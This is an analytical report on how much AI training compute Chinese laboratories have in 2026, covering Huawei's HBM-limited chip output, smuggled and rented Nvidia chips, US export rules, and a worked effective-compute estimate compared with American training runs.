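Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign HBM stockpile in 2026. Its chip production will then depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also need HBM for their accelerators, so Huawei won't get all of CXMT's output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028.

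On these assumptions, Chinese HBM would support Ascend chips equivalent to just under 1 million H100s in 2028, eight times as many as in 2026. Nvidia's output would grow to the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but its compute per gigabyte of HBM would be nine times Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. Slower chips would then limit Huawei's total compute nearly as much as the memory shortage would.

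Smuggled HBM amounting to ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028 would raise the company's total output to about 11 million H100 equivalents, but Epoch AI considers this much smuggling implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China's memory makers together start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. That is still less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

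### Imported, smuggled and rented compute

Chinese laboratories can also use chips that Huawei did not make. The available estimates cover different periods and are rough, but they give an idea of the scale:

| Source | Estimate | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips with HBM | 750,000 in 2026 | 500,000 |
| H200s sold under licence | $2.4 billion, August to October 2026 | about 80,000 |
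| H200s stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 in November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 140,000 in 2024 | about 140,000 |
| Nvidia sales at risk from the new rule on remote access | $44–62 billion in 2027 | 2.8–3.9 million |

The figure of 80,000 H200s assumes a price of $30,000 each. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales yet, some may have come through other channels, or the reported number of chips may be too high. If that number is right, Beijing is keeping out more training compute than Huawei will add this year, and part of China's shortage comes from its own policy. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, as saying that Beijing would rather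 build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia.

Smuggling is difficult to measure because everyone involved hides it. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Newer chips are several times as fast, so a similar number today could provide much more compute.

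Chinese developers can rent chips without bringing them into China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the US bans from sale to China. The report does not describe the evidence, and an export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad.

According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a US licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. A Chinese company could still rent chips owned by a foreign data-centre operator.

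BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the restrictions. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This threshold, which counts linked data centres as one, equals about 300 Blackwell GPUs or 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer's parent company is American.

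The threshold leaves room for experiments and fairly large training runs. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have exceeded it by a factor of 2.7, but 300 Blackwell GPUs could repeat V3's pretraining in about four months at the speed Megatron Core's developers measured. Nvidia had imposed its own limit earlier that month by telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

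The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the BIS rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300, that is 1.1 to 1.55 million GPUs, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Some of that revenue would have come from networking equipment or from customers outside China. But even a quarter of the total would be 700,000 to 970,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as Huawei's entire output in 2026.

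The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies can continue for 90 days, until mid-February 2027, after which they need a licence.

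## How should the effective compute of a restricted lab be estimated?

The number of chips in a country is only a starting point, because no laboratory gets all of them or runs them at full speed. The effective-compute formula instead starts from the chips that one laboratory can use, and multiplies them by four other factors:

| Factor | What to count | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | packages that one laboratory can put into the same run | the developer's own count, or else satellite images and site power |
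| Peak FLOP/s | the dense rating in the number format used for training | the maker's specification, checked against training logs |
| MFU | the average while the run makes progress, on a cluster of similar size | published tokens per second and active parameters |
| Share of time running | time spent on steps that the run keeps | total days compared with steady daily speed |
| Length of the run | calendar days of pretraining | the developer's report |

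Huawei's 1,000 deployed CloudMatrix 384 supernodes have a combined 16-bit peak of about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If all of them served one run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at an MFU of 30 per cent, they would deliver

3 × 10²⁰ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

But these supernodes belong to many customers. A lab with 50 of them would get 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three and a half times what Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. Both results assume that the run is never interrupted.

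### Low, middle and high cases

The next table replaces these round numbers with ranges. Its last column shows the range of results when one factor varies from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supernodes in the run | 20 | 50 | 130 | 1.0 to 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit peak per package | 0.71 PFLOP/s | 0.78 PFLOP/s | 0.78 PFLOP/s | 2.2 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
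| MFU | 17% | 25% | 34% | 1.7 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of time running | 60% | 85% | 93% | 1.7 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Length of the run | 45 days | 90 days | 150 days | 1.2 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Effective compute | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | |

Twenty supernodes is about the size of China Telecom's cluster, and 130 is the most that Meituan's could have had. The low MFU comes from LongCat-2.0, and the high one from the Shenzhen team's post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The high value for the share of time a cluster is running comes from Google. Tech Buzz China assumes 40 to 75 per cent for Ascend clusters, but at 40 per cent LongCat's 35 days of computing would have taken almost three months, so 60 per cent seems low enough for the low value.

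The number of chips affects the estimate most, changing it by a factor of 6.5. The length of the run changes it by a factor of 3.3 and MFU by a factor of 2. Better software and faster links could therefore double a laboratory's effective compute by raising MFU, but having Meituan's cluster instead of China Telecom's would increase it more.

The length of a training run is the easiest factor for a lab to change. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and suggests that this trend may end after 2027. At some point a lab does better to wait for newer chips and algorithms than to start early on old ones. A restricted lab has less to gain from waiting, because Huawei's newest chip on sale is slower than the 910C in 16-bit formats, so it may choose longer runs than an American competitor.

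The low and high cases differ 74-fold because they assume that every factor goes badly or well at once. If the factors varied independently, a more realistic range would be about 7 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But in practice, larger clusters tend to have lower MFU and more interruptions, which makes the combination in the high case especially unlikely.

### Counting chips from outside

The number of chips is also hard to verify when the owner doesn't publish it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates it from outside for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show when a building is finished and when its cooling tower fans are turning, because moving blades leave coloured smears. The cooling equipment indicates how much power the building can use, and Epoch AI converts that power into compute using the efficiency of the chips probably installed there. It also uses company disclosures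 and a reported rack occupancy of about 76 per cent. Treating every rack as full would overstate a building's capacity by about a third.

Epoch AI's estimate for the site in August 2026 is 170 MW and 81,000 H100 equivalents, or about 80 EFLOP/s in 16-bit formats. As a rough check, 170 MW could power about 300 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, with a combined peak of 91 EFLOP/s. The two figures are close, especially given that the site also has older Ascend 910Bs. If one laboratory had the whole site for 90 days, it would get about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the middle values for MFU and running time.

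### Errors that inflate or deflate the estimate

Counting dies as packages doubles the estimate, and confusing the two can also lead analysts to identify the wrong chip. Tech Buzz China ruled out the 910C for LongCat-2.0 because a package has more memory than Meituan described, but a single die's memory would match.

Another common error is to multiply an FP8 peak by an MFU measured against a BF16 peak. DeepSeek-V3 trained on H100s at 37 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 19 per cent of the FP8 peak. Multiplying each percentage by its own peak gives the same useful speed, but multiplying the FP8 peak by 37 per cent would double the estimate. Epoch AI lists Horinger at 160 EFLOP/s of 8-bit operations, but a BF16 run on the site's Ascend chips could use only half of that.

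An estimate of a lab's compute will be too high if it counts planned machines as installed. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, 74 per cent more than in August 2026. In a comparison of scale-up domains, Epoch AI lists the Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips, eight times as many as the largest version on sale has. Even chips that customers have bought may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were operating.

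In the worked example, the largest error would be treating supernodes with different owners as one cluster. That alone would raise the estimate of the laboratory's compute from 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Estimates often ignore the chips a lab needs for inference. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had access to about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. If these were 910C packages, they would fill 42 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, and using them all for training would give about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days in the middle case. Tech Buzz China estimates that such a fleet could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash, and puts demand at 3 to 10 trillion. On those figures, inference would need 18 to 91 per cent of the chips. The demand figure excludes DeepSeek's free chat service,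 so the real share could be higher.

Some errors make the estimate too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) caution that Epoch AI's data cover only verified Chinese computing systems and should be treated as lower bounds. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are also easy to miss. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips in its national total but doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of latency. Latency seems unlikely to prevent this, because the chips in a foreign data centre exchange gradients with each other, and their distance from the engineers in China hardly affects the speed of a training step. A reader commenting on the article makes a similar point and suggests that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

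### How large are the biggest American runs?

Estimates for American models vary widely because most developers don't publish the number of parameters or training tokens. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Anthropic gave a lower figure for its own models in early December 2026, when it disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) relayed the disclosure on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply points out that the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the disclosure says only "most".

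Another LessWrong page, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. The supporting calculation applies the same formula to about 200,000 H100s with a total FP8 peak of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, running for three months at an MFU of 40 per cent, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But 40 per cent is high for FP8. At the 19 per cent that Megatron Core's developers measured on H100s, the same cluster would deliver 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and projects 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028.

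For a Chinese comparison, Tech Buzz China estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot has not published the number of training tokens, so the estimate uses LongCat's figure of 35 trillion.

| Run | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of the middle case |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
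| Middle case, 50 supernodes for 90 days | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | at most 1 × 10²⁶ | at most 4 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 20 |
| Largest models of 2026, forum estimate | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 52 |

At the middle values, about 200 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. They would contain about an eighth of the 910C packages Huawei had made by the end of 2025. Chinese chips could therefore handle a single training run as large as those behind most recent Claude models, if one laboratory can get enough of them. Whether the resulting model would be as good also depends on its data and algorithms.

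Tech Buzz China suggests that the final training run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's compute, with the rest going to experiments, smaller test models and post-training. A model whose final run takes 10²⁶ FLOP might then need 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more in total.

For a model the size of K3, Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish the final training run in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while the same number of Nvidia GB300s could finish it in about five. The 49-day estimate matches the formula's result for a 16-bit peak of 0.5 PFLOP/s, an MFU of 30 per cent and chips running 75 per cent of the time. The whole programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips for much of a year. The lower figure is consistent with the final run using a fifth of the programme's compute, since 50,000 chips would deliver about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 300 days.

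### How much compute do the two countries have?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5 per cent for the end of 2025, counting only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought legally. ChinaTalk adds other Chinese chips, smuggled chips and rented ones, and arrives at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Combining the two sources with the smuggling estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* accounts for most of the difference:

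| Chips | H100 equivalents | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally bought Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 5% |
| Chips from other Chinese makers | 0.2 million | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 1.9 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.9 million | 14% |

The last two rows are the least certain. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, and ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article, which worked backwards from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models, also estimated about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it could easily be a coincidence because the ranges are so wide.

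Chinese government figures provide another check, although the available reports don't state the number format. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports 2,592 EFLOP/s of "intelligent computing power" at the end of September 2026. A ChinaTalk reader cites an official speech that gave 1,590 EFLOP/s for the end of 2025. The 2025 figure equals 1.6 million H100s if it is 16-bit, fairly close to the 1.9 million in the table for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it is 8-bit. The official figures are therefore probably 16-bit, which would put the September total at about 2.6 million H100 equivalents.

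The unit of measurement can change the estimate as much as the choice of chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same Epoch AI ownership data but measures it in gigawatts, which gives China a share of about 11 per cent. That is roughly twice its share of computing power, because chips in China are generally less efficient. Power is therefore a poor measure for comparing what data centres can train, although it is useful for finding them.

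Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as the table's total for chips inside China. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million. About half of OpenAI's compute went to inference that year, but many Chinese companies have to share a similar total and also serve their own users.

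The gap also shows at individual sites. Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American data centre that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. Alibaba's Zhangbei site is larger, at about 130,000 H100 equivalents according to Epoch AI, but has only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

American capacity is also growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, and that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

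### Do Chinese developers say that compute limits them?

On 6 December 2026, Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese company MiniMax, rated its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it. Chi and Xu report that his team responded by redesigning the system. M4 uses sparse attention, which includes only about 0.2 per cent of the data in the calculation, and Yan claimed a 55-fold gain in overall efficiency within two months.

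Yan has reasons to stress the shortage, since it excuses the model's weaknesses and makes the efficiency gain more impressive. But the report appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which would have little reason to exaggerate a shortage in an article that celebrates domestic chips.

The statement that compute is a constraint doesn't show how far behind China is, because any company whose plans grow faster than its supply can truthfully say the same. American laboratories are short of compute as well. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

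Chinese companies' behaviour is better evidence. They rent large numbers of chips abroad, and some buy smuggled ones despite the legal risk and the lack of support from Nvidia. In its earlier comparison of Chinese and Western hardware, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they could not. This behaviour suggests that good training chips are scarce, but not so scarce that training is impossible.

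### Has system design offset the chip controls?

Huawei and some analysts argue that the company has largely made up for its slower chips by connecting them well. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, the newsletter writer Leon Liao argues that the outcome depends mainly on whether UnifiedBus and the supernodes can organise more NPUs into "system-level effective compute", not on any single chip's benchmark score. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, he also counts larger memory pools and software adaptation among Huawei's advantages.

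*Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, by the research firm Forrester, describes UnifiedBus as having turned a weakness into dominance, and praises a flat network that eliminates "hierarchical hops". The network is not flat in CloudMatrix 384, which has two levels of switches that slow reads from other servers.

The better evidence for this side comes from training runs such as LongCat-2.0 and from the Shenzhen team's gains in MFU. Epoch AI, though sceptical overall, describes how such gains could continue. Chinese laboratories optimise their code for Ascend because compute is scarce, their work exposes faults in Huawei's software, and the fixes help every other user. If many useful models need no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a country with far less compute than the United States could still train them.

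Tech Buzz China takes the more moderate position that restrictions slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models and clusters rather than whether they can build them. It estimates that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of a 910C or 950DT.

The other side, which includes Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations, points to limits on manufacturing and memory that keep Huawei's output below 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also notes that Huawei doesn't publish how fast data can move between the two halves of its large supernodes or between any two chips. Huawei's link bandwidth for the Atlas 950 measures how fast a chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly when thousands of other chips are sending too.

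The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. A hundred times Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would be 88 million H100 equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch AI projects for Nvidia in 2028. The paper is more convincing when it estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would also roughly match ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies already had.

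A participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, estimates the compute gap from investment and cost-efficiency. If CloudMatrix is about half as cost-efficient as American systems and American companies invest four to five times as much, they get eight to ten times as much compute. The same participant thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography while American companies run short of power.

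Supporters of the system-level view focus mostly on two factors in the formula, MFU and the number of chips that can work efficiently in one run, while their opponents focus mostly on the total number of chips and the peak speed of each. For national totals, chip count and peak speed matter more. Even if every Ascend chip trained at 100 per cent of its rating and every Nvidia chip at 25 per cent, Huawei's 2026 output would do as much useful work as 3.5 million H100s running at 25 per cent, and Nvidia's would do more than six times as much.

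For a single run, the system-level view is more accurate, because a laboratory or the government can concentrate scarce chips in one place. But those chips can't then be used for other laboratories' experiments or for serving users, so chip manufacturing still limits how many large projects China can support at once.

### What a per-chip threshold misses

A per-chip threshold doesn't limit how many chips a country can buy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's slow H20s while the rules allowed it. Together, those chips would have the rated compute of 224,000 H100s, nearly three times that of the Horinger site. Companies could run trained models on the H20s and keep their faster chips for training.

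Per-chip export limits also don't affect Huawei's own output, while the controls on HBM and chipmaking tools restrict it directly. The US cap on H200 shipments and the 12 million TPP limit on rented data-centre capacity likewise limit quantity, the factor that changed the worked estimate most.

Thresholds for a single training run have a different weakness. The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models apparently stayed at or below that level. backslashN worries that this undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring all sufficiently large clusters. The formula supports this concern, since it implies that 200 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, drawing about 110 MW, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and 100 could do it in 180. Data centres of that size are visible from space, but there will soon be many, and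 a satellite can't show whether their chips are training a model or serving users.

Tracking a country's usable compute would therefore require information about each factor. HBM and wafer production limit the number of domestic chips, while power, cooling and rack occupancy help locate the ones in use. Observers would also need to know who controls each cluster, which supernodes share a network fast enough for training, and how much of their time goes to inference. They can check MFU using published token counts, active parameters and daily training speeds if the developer states whether it counts chips by die or by package.

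Chips rented abroad are harder to track, because customs records and Chinese production figures don't show who uses them. ChinaTalk proposes that cloud providers identify their customers and report Chinese use to the US government. Its median estimate for rented compute is about 1 million H100 equivalents, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. Leaving out rented compute could therefore distort the national total more than any plausible error in estimating the efficiency of Huawei's supernodes.
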